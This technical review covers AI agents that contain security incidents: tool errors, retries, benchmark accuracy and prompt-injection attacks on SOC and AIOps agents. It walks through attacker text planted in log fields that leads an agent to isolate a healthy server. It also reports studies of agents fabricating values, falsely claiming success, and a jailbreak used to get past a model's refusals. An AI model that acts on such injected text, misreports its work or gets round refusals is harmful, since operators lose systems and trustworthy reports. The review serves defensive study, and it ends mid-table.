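MCP separates two kinds of error. A protocol error means something is wrong with the request, such as its structure. The client may show it to the model, but the model is less likely to fix it. An execution error means the request was well formed but the tool failed, perhaps because a value was out of range or Defender rejected the action. It comes back as a tool result with `isError: true`, and clients should show it to the model so it can correct the arguments and try again.

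`isError` has no value for an unknown outcome. If the executor loses contact with Defender halfway through an isolation and reports an ordinary execution error, the model may retry. A safer result has the status `unknown`, includes the action ID and names a tool the model can use to look up the action.

`isolate_host` returns an action ID, which a second tool, perhaps called `get_action`, accepts as a handle. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that a call with an expired handle return an error stating that it has expired, so that the model can create a new one. This is sensible for the standard's own example, a shopping basket, but creating a new handle for an isolation would mean ordering the isolation again. The error should instead direct the model to check the host's current state. For long jobs, MCP also has an optional Tasks extension, in which the client polls for progress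 with `tasks/get`.

### Valid results that are wrong

A result can match its schema and still be false. A poorly written executor might copy `requested_state` into `observed_state` without checking the server. A result can also go out of date. Microsoft notes that on Linux, Defender ends a machine's isolation when an administrator adds or changes a rule in iptables, the system's firewall. The original order would presumably still have the status `Succeeded`. An intruder who chooses a program's name or command line can also put instructions for the model in the result's string fields.

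Agents are poor at noticing bad data in a result labelled as successful. In an experiment in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026), a model had to look up values such as account balances with a tool that never returned a usable one. Under a typical system prompt, none of the model's answers were dishonest when the result was labelled `status: error`, but 45.3% were when the label was `status: ok` and the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". The dishonest answers either presented a value the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for withholding the value. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is now old, but three others showed similar effects in a smaller test.

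Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found much the same with real files and databases. They injected faults into 2,100 runs by four agents. When a tool returned incomplete data that looked plausible, agents asserted a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system denied access to a file, the rate fell to 15.3%, and most agents reported that they had failed. Telling the agents never to invent a value did not help with incomplete data, probably because they hadn't detected that anything was missing.

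A search for recent logins might return the first 50 of 200 records without indicating that there are more. The agent could then conclude that the intruder's account never signed in. If the result included both the number of records returned and the total, the agent could detect that some were missing. The executor could also mark the result as incomplete.

Sethi and colleagues also tested a prompt that required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. This cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% overall. It seems to work because it gives the model an explicit alternative to answering. It would not help if the result looked complete and correct.

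### When the reply goes missing

Suppose that the executor waits at most 30 seconds for Defender to reply:

1. At 02:06:10 the executor sends the order to isolate the payments server.
2. At 02:06:12 Defender creates the action record and replies, but a network fault loses the reply.
3. At 02:06:25 the endpoint sensor cuts the server off.
4. At 02:06:40 the executor stops waiting.

The isolation has worked, but the executor has received no reply, which would also happen if the order had never arrived or was still on its way. If the executor reports a failure, the agent may send the order again or try something more drastic, such as stopping the payment software. Meanwhile, the shop is offline and nobody knows they need to release the server.

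A second isolation order usually does no harm because the server is already offline, but it does harm if it restarts a timer or arrives after an analyst has released the server. For example, an analyst might trace the alert to a backup tool and reconnect the server at 02:40, and a delayed retry might isolate it again at 02:41. If that takes another forty minutes to fix, the shop loses another 2,000 payments.

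Repeating other actions can be worse. A firewall tool might add a new rule each time an agent calls it to block an address. After a retry there are two rules, and the address stays blocked if an analyst removes only one.

So before it retries, the executor should check whether Defender already has a record of its order. Defender requires a comment with every isolation order and keeps it in the action record. The executor can put its own ID, such as `act-7731`, in the comment and search recent records for it. If it finds the record, it can track that action to completion without sending a second order. It should also check whether anyone has released the server in the meantime.

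Finding no record doesn't prove that the order is lost. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't always prevent duplicates. Suppose an agent always completes its task within ten minutes when its first request never arrives, which it can do only by sending the request again. If the first request is instead delayed by an hour, every check during those ten minutes gives the same result as if it had never arrived, so the agent sends a second request and both eventually take effect. The agent can avoid this by waiting if it knows the longest possible delay, but few services publish one.

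### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a unique code that the caller attaches to every attempt at the same operation. The service stores the key and the outcome. If it receives the key again, it returns the first outcome without repeating the action.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a rule for when a retry is justified:

*AdmitRetry* = *ProtectedReplay* ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*: (*Terminal*(*w*) ∧ *EffectFree*(*w*))

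*W* is the set of situations that fit the available evidence. The agent may retry if a valid key protects the repeat, or if in every one of those situations the first attempt has ended and had no effect. Their simulation shows what happens when a status check finds nothing. The numbers are how many times the action takes effect:

| Next step | First request never ran | First request still on its way | First request ran, but the check is out of date |
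|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait or give up | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Li measured the effect of keys in 25,930 runs with nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work. When a reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before trying again. They duplicated the action in only 0.5% of those runs, but in 56% of runs where the first request was still on its way. Li also tested four of the models with keys available for every action that needed one. The agents almost always used them, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

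Waiting was less reliable. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs. Client software that retried automatically cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because it repeated requests before the model could check anything.

Models still sometimes choose the wrong key. In Li's tests, none of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original key produced a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, and each caused a duplicate. Liu and colleagues found that the label on a second, invalid key could mislead GPT-5.6 Luna. The model used the right key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models used the right key in every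 trial.

The executor should therefore create the key without giving the model access to it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, calculate the key from the agent's ID, the type of action, its arguments and a block of time. But a retry that falls into the next block gets a different key, so the service would treat it as a new order. And if an analyst releases the server and the agent has good reason to isolate it again within the same block, the service could mistake the new order for a repeat. A random key, which the executor saves before the first attempt, avoids both problems. The service must also store the key for long enough. If it deletes keys after 24 hours, it could not protect an isolation order that stays active for three days.

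Defender's action record has an `externalID` field, but Microsoft describes it as a way to match records, not as a guarantee against repeats, and does not list it among the isolation call's parameters. The executor can use its own keys to stop the agent from ordering the same isolation twice, but if Defender's reply doesn't arrive, it must search the records and check the server. It must make the same checks after a 500-level error, for which Microsoft advises sending the request again. In Li's tests, even the strongest models duplicated the action in 8% of runs when the service returned such an error after the action had taken effect.

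### False reports of success

Agents rarely notice the duplicates they cause. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Agents also claim success after failures they can see. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a failed tool call and asked them to respond to the user. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that had not happened. Sethi and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no dishonesty after a clear error. The difference is probably pressure from the user. In the first three models Zhu and colleagues tested, false claims were close to zero under neutral requests but reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers. A SOC manager who asks "Is the server isolated, yes or no?" may create the same conditions.

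False claims fell considerably, to 0.8%, when the models had to use a fixed report format that listed the status, evidence, limitation and next action separately. The test included only failed calls, so it can't show whether the format makes models treat real successes as uncertain.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines longer tasks in simulated customer service. Agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 48% of the retail tasks they failed. In a telecoms test, where the simulated customer could also check the result, the figure was 3%. This suggests that independent checking reduces false claims of success, although the tasks differed in other ways.

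Asking a second model to review the agent's work is a weak safeguard. Advani had several models judge whether agents had finished their tasks. The best scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, mainly because the judges gave too much weight to confident language. A simple word-frequency classifier did better. When it flagged a tenth of all cases, it caught 72% of the false claims of success, but half of its flags were false alarms.

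None of these studies tested containment tools, so the rates in a SOC could be quite different. But software can often check the outcome of containment directly. Before the agent closes the incident, the executor can compare the agent's claim that the payments server is offline with a fresh `observed_state`, and send the case to an analyst if the two disagree.

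## How often do agents choose the wrong action or target?

An executor can confirm that the payments server is offline, but that does not show that it should be. An agent's decision can go wrong in four ways:

| Error | Example on the payments server | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the alert | The agent takes a new backup tool for an intruder, or an intruder for a backup tool | More evidence, such as the change records |
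| Choosing the wrong action | The attack is real, but the agent isolates the whole server when ending one program would have been enough | A rule or a person that weighs the cost of the action |
| Choosing the wrong target | The agent means to end process 4812 and writes 4182 | A comparison with the live machine |
| Forming the call badly | The agent leaves out a required field | The schema validator |

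The executor rejects a badly formed call, but the other three errors can all occur in a valid one. They are also easy to confuse with one another afterwards. For example, an agent that mistakes the backup tool for an intruder may then choose the right action for a real intruder, so the error is in its judgement rather than its choice of action. Attackers can induce these errors, but agents also make them on their own.

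### Investigating an incident

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven models on the work of a junior analyst. The first part of its benchmark, SIABench, has 25 attacks and 229 questions about them, adapted from online training exercises. Each attack comes with the evidence an analyst would have, such as a recording of network traffic, a copy of a machine's memory or a suspicious PDF. The agent runs forensic tools from a Linux command line, reads a summary of their output, and continues until it answers, gives up or runs out of turns.

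The researchers rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer. In one exercise, the original question was which address was responsible for a port scan, an attempt to find which of a machine's network entry points are open. The new question is whether there is any evidence of a scan and, if so, where it came from. This is closer to real work, because analysts aren't told in advance what the attacker did.

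These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Attacks with every question right | Average share of questions right | Wrong answers | Gave up or ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8 of 25 | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 25 | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 of 25 | 71% | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 25 | 58% | 19% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 25 | 7% | 23% | 71% |

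Newer models fail less often, but more of their failures are confident wrong answers. GPT-4o gave up on about a quarter of the questions and GPT-5 almost never did, so confident wrong answers made up 42% of GPT-4o's failures and 77% of GPT-5's. For containment, giving up is the better way to fail because the case goes to an analyst, whereas a confident wrong answer can lead to a tool call.

The two best models correctly answered 90% or more of the questions about port scans and other early reconnaissance, compared with 74% of those about how the attacker had avoided detection, which often involve disguised code. On the one hard exercise in memory analysis, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered a third of the questions correctly and GPT-5 about a quarter. An intruder on the payments server who hides well is more dangerous and harder for the agent to recognise.

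Jajodia and colleagues traced most of these two models' failures to wrong commands and to earlier mistakes that left the agent unable to answer later questions. The wrong commands, which included bad syntax and the wrong parameters for a forensic tool, are the closest SIABench comes to measuring badly formed calls. As an example of an earlier mistake, an agent that can't extract a malicious PDF from the recorded traffic can't answer any of the questions about that PDF.

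Some of the exercises have published solutions that the models may have seen in training, so the researchers reworded the scenarios and renamed the files to make memorised answers less useful. They also tested GPT-5 on four exercises published after its training data ended. It got 17 of 20 questions right, although three of the four exercises were rated easy. GPT-5 returned policy-violation errors on some scenarios, because analysing malware can look like writing it, and the researchers had to use a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training) to finish the test. A SOC agent that met such an error during an incident might stop.

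Both leading models date from 2025, so current ones probably do better. But a higher score would still measure only analysis, because no SIABench task involves isolating a machine or ending a process.

The same is true of two other benchmarks. In ExCyTIn-Bench, which Microsoft researchers published in July 2025, an agent searches 57 tables of logs from eight simulated attacks to answer 589 questions, with partial credit for useful steps along the way. The best model originally tested scored 0.37 out of 1, and by October Microsoft was reporting 0.56 for GPT-5. CyberSOCEval, from Meta and CrowdStrike, uses multiple-choice questions about malware and threat reports. When it came out in September 2025, models correctly answered between 15% and 28% of the malware questions and about half of the threat report questions. The test covers part of the judgement an analyst needs, but the model runs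 no tools, so the test doesn't measure how an agent would act on that judgement.

### Few real attacks among many alerts

The second part of SIABench tests judgement more directly. The agent receives one network alert and the recorded traffic, and decides whether the alert is real. Of the 135 alerts, 55 came from attacks and 80 from harmless traffic. GPT-5 recognised 52 of the attacks and cleared all 80 harmless alerts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised 54 attacks but judged seven harmless alerts to be real. GPT-4o-mini, a much smaller model, made that mistake on 34 harmless alerts.

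These are good scores, but 41% of the alerts in the test were real, and in a SOC the share can be far lower. Suppose that 10,000 alerts include 10 real attacks, and that an agent detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts:

- It flags 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real attacks.
- It flags 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 harmless alerts.
- The share of flagged alerts that are real is 9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9), or about 9%.

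If the agent isolated a machine each time, about ten of every eleven isolations would be mistakes, even though the agent judges 99% of all alerts correctly. In general, if *r* is the share of alerts that are real, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

*share of flagged alerts that are real* = *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

When real attacks are rare, the false alarm rate *f* matters much more than the detection rate *d*. Raising *d* from 99% to 100% barely changes the 9%, while cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% raises it to about 50%.

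The share of real alerts varies a good deal. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) puts it at 5.8% for AI-related alerts in SOCs, with 94.1% classed as noise. The table applies the formula to that figure and to Claude 4.5 Sonnet's error rates in SIABench:

| Agent | Share of alerts that are real | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flagged alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
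| Hypothetical | 0.1% | 99% | 1% | 9% |
| Hypothetical | 5.8% | 99% | 1% | 86% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 41%, as in SIABench | 98% | 8.8% | 89% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.1% | 98% | 8.8% | 1% |

The last two rows apply the same model's error rates to different mixes of alerts. On the benchmark's mix, nearly nine in ten of its warnings are right, but if ten in 10,000 alerts were attacks, only about one warning in ninety would be right. The model's error rates could also differ on another organisation's alerts.

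GPT-5 cleared all 80 harmless alerts, but an agent with a false-alarm rate of 1% would have a 45% chance of doing the same (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). The test is therefore too small to distinguish GPT-5 from the hypothetical agent, 91% of whose warnings are wrong.

Microsoft claims 99% precision for Defender's automatic isolation. If ten in every 10,000 alerts are attacks, an agent would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless alert in 100,000 to match that. A tester would need to run about 300,000 harmless alerts without a false alarm to be 95% confident of a rate that low. An agent can get closer to 99% precision by acting only on the clearest cases and passing the rest to an analyst, but it will then contain fewer real attacks by itself.

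A second check can also help. If another test with the same error rates examined every flagged alert, about 9.8 real attacks and one harmless alert would remain, so 91% of the remaining alerts would be real. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same out-of-date record of what the server does, the second will probably repeat the first's error.

### Ten steps in a row

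An agent that handles the payments server alert might take ten steps, from reading the alert to confirming the isolation. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, all ten succeed about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). At 95% per step, the figure drops to 60%. For 99% of whole runs to succeed, each step would have to succeed 99.9% of the time.

Real errors are often connected. If the agent opens the wrong server's record at step two, it will request that server's logins at step three and search that server's changes at step four. A single difficulty in an incident can also cause errors at several steps.

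If each of the ten steps fails in 1% of runs, between 90% and 99% of runs succeed, however the failures are connected. The rate is 90% if no two failures occur in the same run, and 99% if all the failures occur in the same runs. The results for SIABench suggest that errors do cluster. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 82% of questions correctly, and the average attack has about nine questions. If its errors had been independent, it should have answered every question correctly on about four of the 25 attacks, but it did so on eight. Differences in the number of questions per attack may explain part of the gap.

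Checks within a run are less reliable when errors are connected. Suppose the agent opens the record for the wrong server at step two, then compares its target with that record at step eight. The two will match, and the agent will isolate the wrong machine after appearing to confirm the target. A separate program that looks up the original alert could still catch the mistake.

Some tests of tool use measure whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task. The best known is τ-bench, which the company Sierra published in 2024. An agent has to help simulated customers of a shop or an airline while following the company's rules. The main check is whether the database ends up in the right state, so refunding the wrong order and refunding an order that didn't qualify both count as failures. Its measure *pass^k* is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all *k* attempts. If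 the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick *k* successes divided by the number of ways to pick any *k* attempts:

*pass^k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over all tasks

In the original results, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt but only about 25% in all eight attempts. Newer models do much better, but the pattern of errors is still instructive. If GPT-4o's errors had been independent, it would have completed only about 2% of the tasks (0.61⁸) in all eight attempts, so it must have succeeded at some tasks nearly every time and failed at others nearly every time. A SOC that ran an agent three times and took the majority verdict would therefore remove the agent's occasional slips but not its consistent mistakes. If the agent always mistakes a certain backup tool for an intruder, all three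 runs will probably agree.

### Weighing an attack against the response

An agent choosing between containment actions has to compare the harm of the attack with the harm of the response. CAGE-2 is a public test that scores both. The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, released it in 2022 as a competition for automated defenders. It simulates a network of 13 machines, including office computers, enterprise servers and an operational server whose loss would harm the organisation most.

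On each turn the defender chooses one action. It can analyse a machine, remove malicious programs from it, set up a decoy service to distract the attacker, or restore the machine to a clean state. Removal does not work once an intruder has administrator control, but restoration does. The defender starts at zero and loses points as follows:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| An intruder has administrator control of an office computer | −0.1 per turn |
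| An intruder has administrator control of an enterprise or operational server | −1 per turn |
| An intruder disrupts the operational server | −10 per turn |
| The defender restores any machine | −1 each time |

The penalty for restoring a machine represents the work people lose while it is unavailable. It stops a defender from winning by constantly restoring everything. If an intruder controls an enterprise server, restoring it is worthwhile if that prevents more than one further turn of control. Restoring an office computer has to prevent more than ten turns, unless the intruder would use that computer to reach something more valuable. The competition also includes an opponent that does nothing, against which every restoration only lowers the defender's score.

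Many of the entries used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices earn the best score. A defender built on a language model has since matched the strongest reinforcement-learning agent submitted. This result is better evidence of how well an agent chooses actions than any question-answering score, because the defender lost points for the disruption it caused. Defenders with equal scores can still behave differently. Ten needless restorations lower the score exactly as much as one turn of disruption to the operational server, and a company might much prefer one to the other.

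The simulation also makes the choice of target unusually easy. The defender picks from a short list of machines that all exist, so it can't invent an ID, kill a new program that has reused an old process ID, or block an address that two machines share. Restoring any machine deducts one point, whether it is an office computer or the operational server and whether or not it was compromised, although the consequences vary widely in real networks. CAGE-2 also has no change records to search, and its attackers follow scripts.

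These tests cover the four errors very unevenly:

| Test | Misjudging the alert | Wrong action | Wrong target | Badly formed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIABench, investigation | In part | No | No | Only where it leads to a failed question |
| SIABench, alerts | Yes | No | No | No |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | In part | No | No | Only where it lowers the score |
| CyberSOCEval | In part | No | No | No |
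| τ-bench | No | Yes, for customer service | Yes, but not separately | Only where the task fails |
| CAGE-2 | Only through the total score | Yes | Only through the total score | No |

None of them reports how often an agent gives a valid order to isolate the wrong server, the error that would worry a shop owner most. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in research on agents that run networks and IT systems. The evidence was comparatively strong for reading data and diagnosing faults, but much less complete for changing configurations or acting without supervision. They also warn against treating evidence about a tool as evidence about agents that use it. For instance, a program that checks network changes may work well, but that doesn't show that a language-model agent has ever used it successfully.

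A final score can hide errors even when the agent does act. Nie and colleagues point out that completing a task does not show that an agent used the evidence faithfully, stayed within scope or respected its permissions. An agent that misreads the logs but isolates the right server still receives a full score, though it may isolate the wrong server next time.

### A survey about risky recommendations

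In a survey by Illumio, a company that sells network segmentation software, 35% of respondents said that AI had made a recommendation that would have created a security risk if someone had followed it (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). TechRadar's story of 29 October 2026, *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* (Cawley, 2026), is probably about the same survey, since the wording and dates fit. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) appears to have covered it a week earlier.

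The 35% is the share of respondents who reported risky AI recommendations, not the share of recommendations that were risky. The survey asked 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets about problems in their organisations over the past year. A company whose AI made one bad recommendation in 10,000 counts the same as one whose AI made five in ten. To calculate an error rate, Illumio would have needed the number of recommendations and a reviewed sample of them.

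The figure could be too high or too low even as a share of organisations. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as a security risk, and "AI" could mean an agent in the SOC or a chatbot that suggested an unsafe setting to a programmer. Only 67% of the organisations used AI in security operations. On the other hand, people can report only the bad recommendations they noticed. According to Zorz, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI used their systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took, so many could have missed some bad recommendations. Illumio also has an interest in the answer, because its products limit what a misbehaving program can reach.

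The survey is more useful as evidence of how much authority companies are prepared to give AI. Lagonsin reports that 26% of respondents were comfortable with AI granting or revoking access permissions unsupervised, which is close to the power to disable an account. 24% said that AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action, though such an action may still have had the right target.

*The best defense against AI attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 63% of practitioners in SANS's 2026 AI survey saw significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, a much larger share than a year earlier. They complained mainly about false positives, difficulty spotting new threats, and confident output that turned out to be wrong. These are mostly errors of judgement. Wrong targets may not be among the main complaints because agents seldom choose them, or because few teams yet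 let an agent act without approval.

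## Can an attacker turn the agent against the network it defends?

Researchers have turned agents that run IT systems against those systems, and SOC agents are open to the same method. The method is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The agent then misjudges the alert or picks the wrong target, as it might by accident, but the attacker chooses the mistake.

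### Attackers write part of the log

A SOC agent reads records of what attackers did, and attackers write some of the contents. Anyone who can reach a website can choose the address they request and the browser name they send, and the server may log both. A failed login often leaves a record of whatever the visitor typed as a username. An intruder on a machine can choose filenames and the arguments of each program they run, and the endpoint sensor reports those.

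In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) call this input "hostile by construction". They assume that an attacker wants to make the model follow instructions in a log line, make it recommend action against a healthy machine, or extract confidential log data through its reply.

An attacker can still put instructions to the model in a log that is encoded as JSON. A parser uses the quotation marks around a string to find where it begins and ends, so a properly encoded username can't turn into a new field. But the model receives the field names, punctuation and username as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the format stops it from following instructions in the username. A schema helps only where it prevents the attacker from entering free text, for example by limiting a field to "isolated", "not_isolated" and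 "unknown". A command line can hold thousands of characters, which leaves ample room for instructions.

### From a username to a healthy server

Imagine that an attacker wants to take the online shop down but has no access to the company's network. The payments server is healthy. The shop's public login page runs on another machine, `web-02`, which produces this record:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T02:01:44Z",
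  "host": "web-02",
  "event": "login_failed",
  "source_ip": "203.0.113.50",
  "username": "TEXT CHOSEN BY THE ATTACKER"
}
```

The attack could then go like this:

1. The attacker fails to log in several hundred times, entering a short passage of text as the username.
2. The failures raise an alert, and the agent starts to investigate.
3. The agent searches the logs of `web-02` and reads the attacker's text, which blames the failures on the payments server and presents isolation as the remedy.
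4. The agent accepts this explanation and looks up the payments server's ID in the inventory.
5. It writes a valid `isolate_host` request, and the executor takes the payments server offline.

The request has the right format, the ID belongs to a real machine, and the agent has permission to isolate it. The attacker needed neither the ID nor a password, because the agent supplied the ID and used its own permission. A careful agent would check the payments server for signs of an intruder before step 5 and find none.

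Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it has privileges that someone without them can lead it to misuse. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrites it. The executor in the example above checks whether the agent is allowed to isolate the payments server, and it is. To catch the attack, the executor would also have to trace the idea to a stranger's username.

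### The "AI Oops" experiments

The most thorough test of this attack is in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026). AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents read telemetry to find out why a service has failed, then recommend or carry out a repair.

The attacker in the study is an outsider who can only use the application's public interface. They start with no knowledge of the company's internal systems, the agent, its model, or whether a person reviews the agent's decisions. The defender doesn't expect the attack.

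An automated tool first explores the application. It then sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in every field it can safely change, because applications tend to log errors along with the input that caused them. The burst of errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent.

The text gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and proposes a harmful "repair". It offers the agent an easy answer to the problem it is already trying to solve, rather than telling it to abandon its task. The researchers call this adversarial reward-hacking.

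They tested three applications from AIOpsLab, a public benchmark, with two agent designs and two models. The attacker tried to get the agent to install software from a malicious source, return to a version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. That makes 36 combinations, and the researchers ran each five times, for 180 trials. The attack succeeded in 90% of them:

| What varied | Success rate |
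|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Older version 93%, malicious source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's, so the 90% is the rate of bad recommendations, not of completed break-ins. Another model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

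The attack can work even when little of the attacker's text reaches the telemetry. In the online shop, only 5.5% of the malicious requests left any of the text there, but the attack still worked in 92% of trials. The hotel application was the hardest to attack because the text could enter only through web addresses, where the encoding garbled it.

Well-known prompt injections did much worse. The researchers tried ten stock phrases, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions, three times each on the setup that had been easiest to fool. None succeeded, and in just over half of the runs the agent recognised the text as malicious. A SOC that tests its agent only with stock phrases could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

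Approval gates may also be weaker than they seem against this attack. Agents often added true details to the false explanation, such as the exact version of the company's web server, which the attacker had not supplied. An analyst who checked the version would find it correct and might trust the rest.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are both old by the standards of late 2026. The attack failed more often against GPT-4.1 than against GPT-4o, and it would probably fail more often still against current models. The researchers also ran GPT-4.1 with the stronger agent design on a schedule, without an alert to start it, and the attack worked in 11 of 15 runs.

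### Removing the attacker's text

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield. Before the agent reads the telemetry, AIOpsShield removes text that outsiders could have written. To set it up, the defender runs the attack tool against their own application with a harmless marker in place of the attacker's text. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. A language model drafts a template for each type of record that contains such a field, and software tests the template.

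When the agent later asks for logs, the shield replaces the contents of those fields with labels. The username in the example above might become `User#12`. A given username always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one name appears in 300 failed logins. Staff can read the original logs.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the shield in place, none succeeded. They then tested whether the shield interfered with normal work by giving an agent 12 ordinary troubleshooting tasks, three times each. The agent succeeded in 18 of the 36 attempts without the shield and 17 with it.

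That is a small loss in performance, but the tasks were unlikely to reveal a large one. They involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and an agent can diagnose either without reading anything a visitor typed. The repeated attacks also weren't designed to get round the shield. The shield could fail if the setup misses a field or a record has no regular structure, and it doesn't cover text that reaches the agent some other way, such as through a malicious tool.

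### Security logs need the text

Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to transfer easily to AI-run SOCs, though they did not test it there. Their defence would transfer less well because it relies on three properties of IT operations: the defender can list every kind of record in advance, the records have a regular structure, and text from users rarely helps to explain a fault.

Most security logs have a regular structure, but the other two properties are doubtful. A SOC collects records from many products and machines, and an intruder can run programs that nobody there has seen before. Text from outsiders is also often the evidence:

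| Field | What the agent can still learn from a label | What the label hides |
|---|---|---|
| Username | How often the same name appears | Whether the name belongs to an administrator |
| Web address | How many visitors requested it | An attempt to break into the database |
| Filename | Which other machines have a file with that name | A program posing as a PDF |
| Command line | Whether the same command ran elsewhere | An order to delete the backups |

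The command line may be the best way to tell whether the strange program on the payments server is a backup tool or belongs to an intruder. An agent that saw only `Command#7` would be hard to trick through that field, but it would also be worse at identifying programs like this one.

Ordinary software could recover some of what the labels hide. It could check whether a username belongs to an administrator, identify a file's real type, or compare a web address with known attack patterns, then pass the agent only the result. For text that needs interpretation, a second model with no tools could read the original and return one of a few fixed categories, such as "backup", "deletes data" or "unclear". An attacker might still fool the second model into choosing "backup", but couldn't use it to send the agent the name of a healthy server. This design would probably suit a SOC better than removing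 all the text, but it would need testing on real investigations.

### Filters, separation and training

**Filters** look for hostile text and block it. Pasquini and colleagues ran three filters on every line their agents received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all the attacks, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, missed 85%. None flagged a harmless line.

A filter that Koutidis and colleagues tested caught 94.5% of 200 hostile inputs, but all 200 came from published collections of harmful prompts or were disguised versions of them. The filter is meant to let through logs that describe an attack and block logs that contain instructions from an attacker. A false diagnosis looks like a description, so it could well get through. Filters are useful against careless attackers, but passing the filter doesn't prove that a log is safe.

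**Separation** tracks where text came from and limits what untrusted text can affect. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes several such systems. FIDES attaches trust labels to data, carries them through later messages and tool calls, and can hide the contents of a tool's output from the model. RTBAS uses models to identify which pieces of text an action depends on. It stopped every targeted attack in AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, and the agents completed only slightly less of their work.

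In a SOC, the executor could accept an isolation target only from a field the endpoint sensor fills in, never from a username. That rule would have stopped the attack on the payments server. It gives a stronger guarantee than a filter because it doesn't depend on recognising hostile text.

The guarantee holds only while the labels are correct. The executor has to assign them, since an attacker can write a false source into a log line. The labels also have to be kept when the agent summarises its work. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of agents' long-term memory in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but lost the limits on how far to trust it. A SOC agent with this fault could read an attacker's text on Monday, save it as a note about the payments server, and treat the note as established fact on Friday. Conversely, if one untrusted line makes a whole summary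 untrusted, the agent may be unable to act on anything.

Separation also can't establish that evidence is true. An agent deciding whether to isolate a server has to rely partly on what attackers wrote in the logs, and an attacker can create misleading evidence without giving the model any instructions. For example, an attacker could fail to log in to an employee's account a hundred times so that the SOC disables it. Bilal and colleagues accordingly treat prompt attacks and corrupted operational evidence as separate threats.

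Training makes a model less likely to obey hostile text. Pasquini and colleagues think this training is why the stock phrases failed. But a SOC wants its agent to notice a good explanation in the logs and act on it. The tailored attack exploits that ability, so training it away would make the agent less useful. A low success rate also gives limited protection when an attacker can easily try many times. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

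### Poisoned tools and stolen credentials

Attackers can also misuse an agent without touching the logs:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | How it reaches the network |
|---|---|---|
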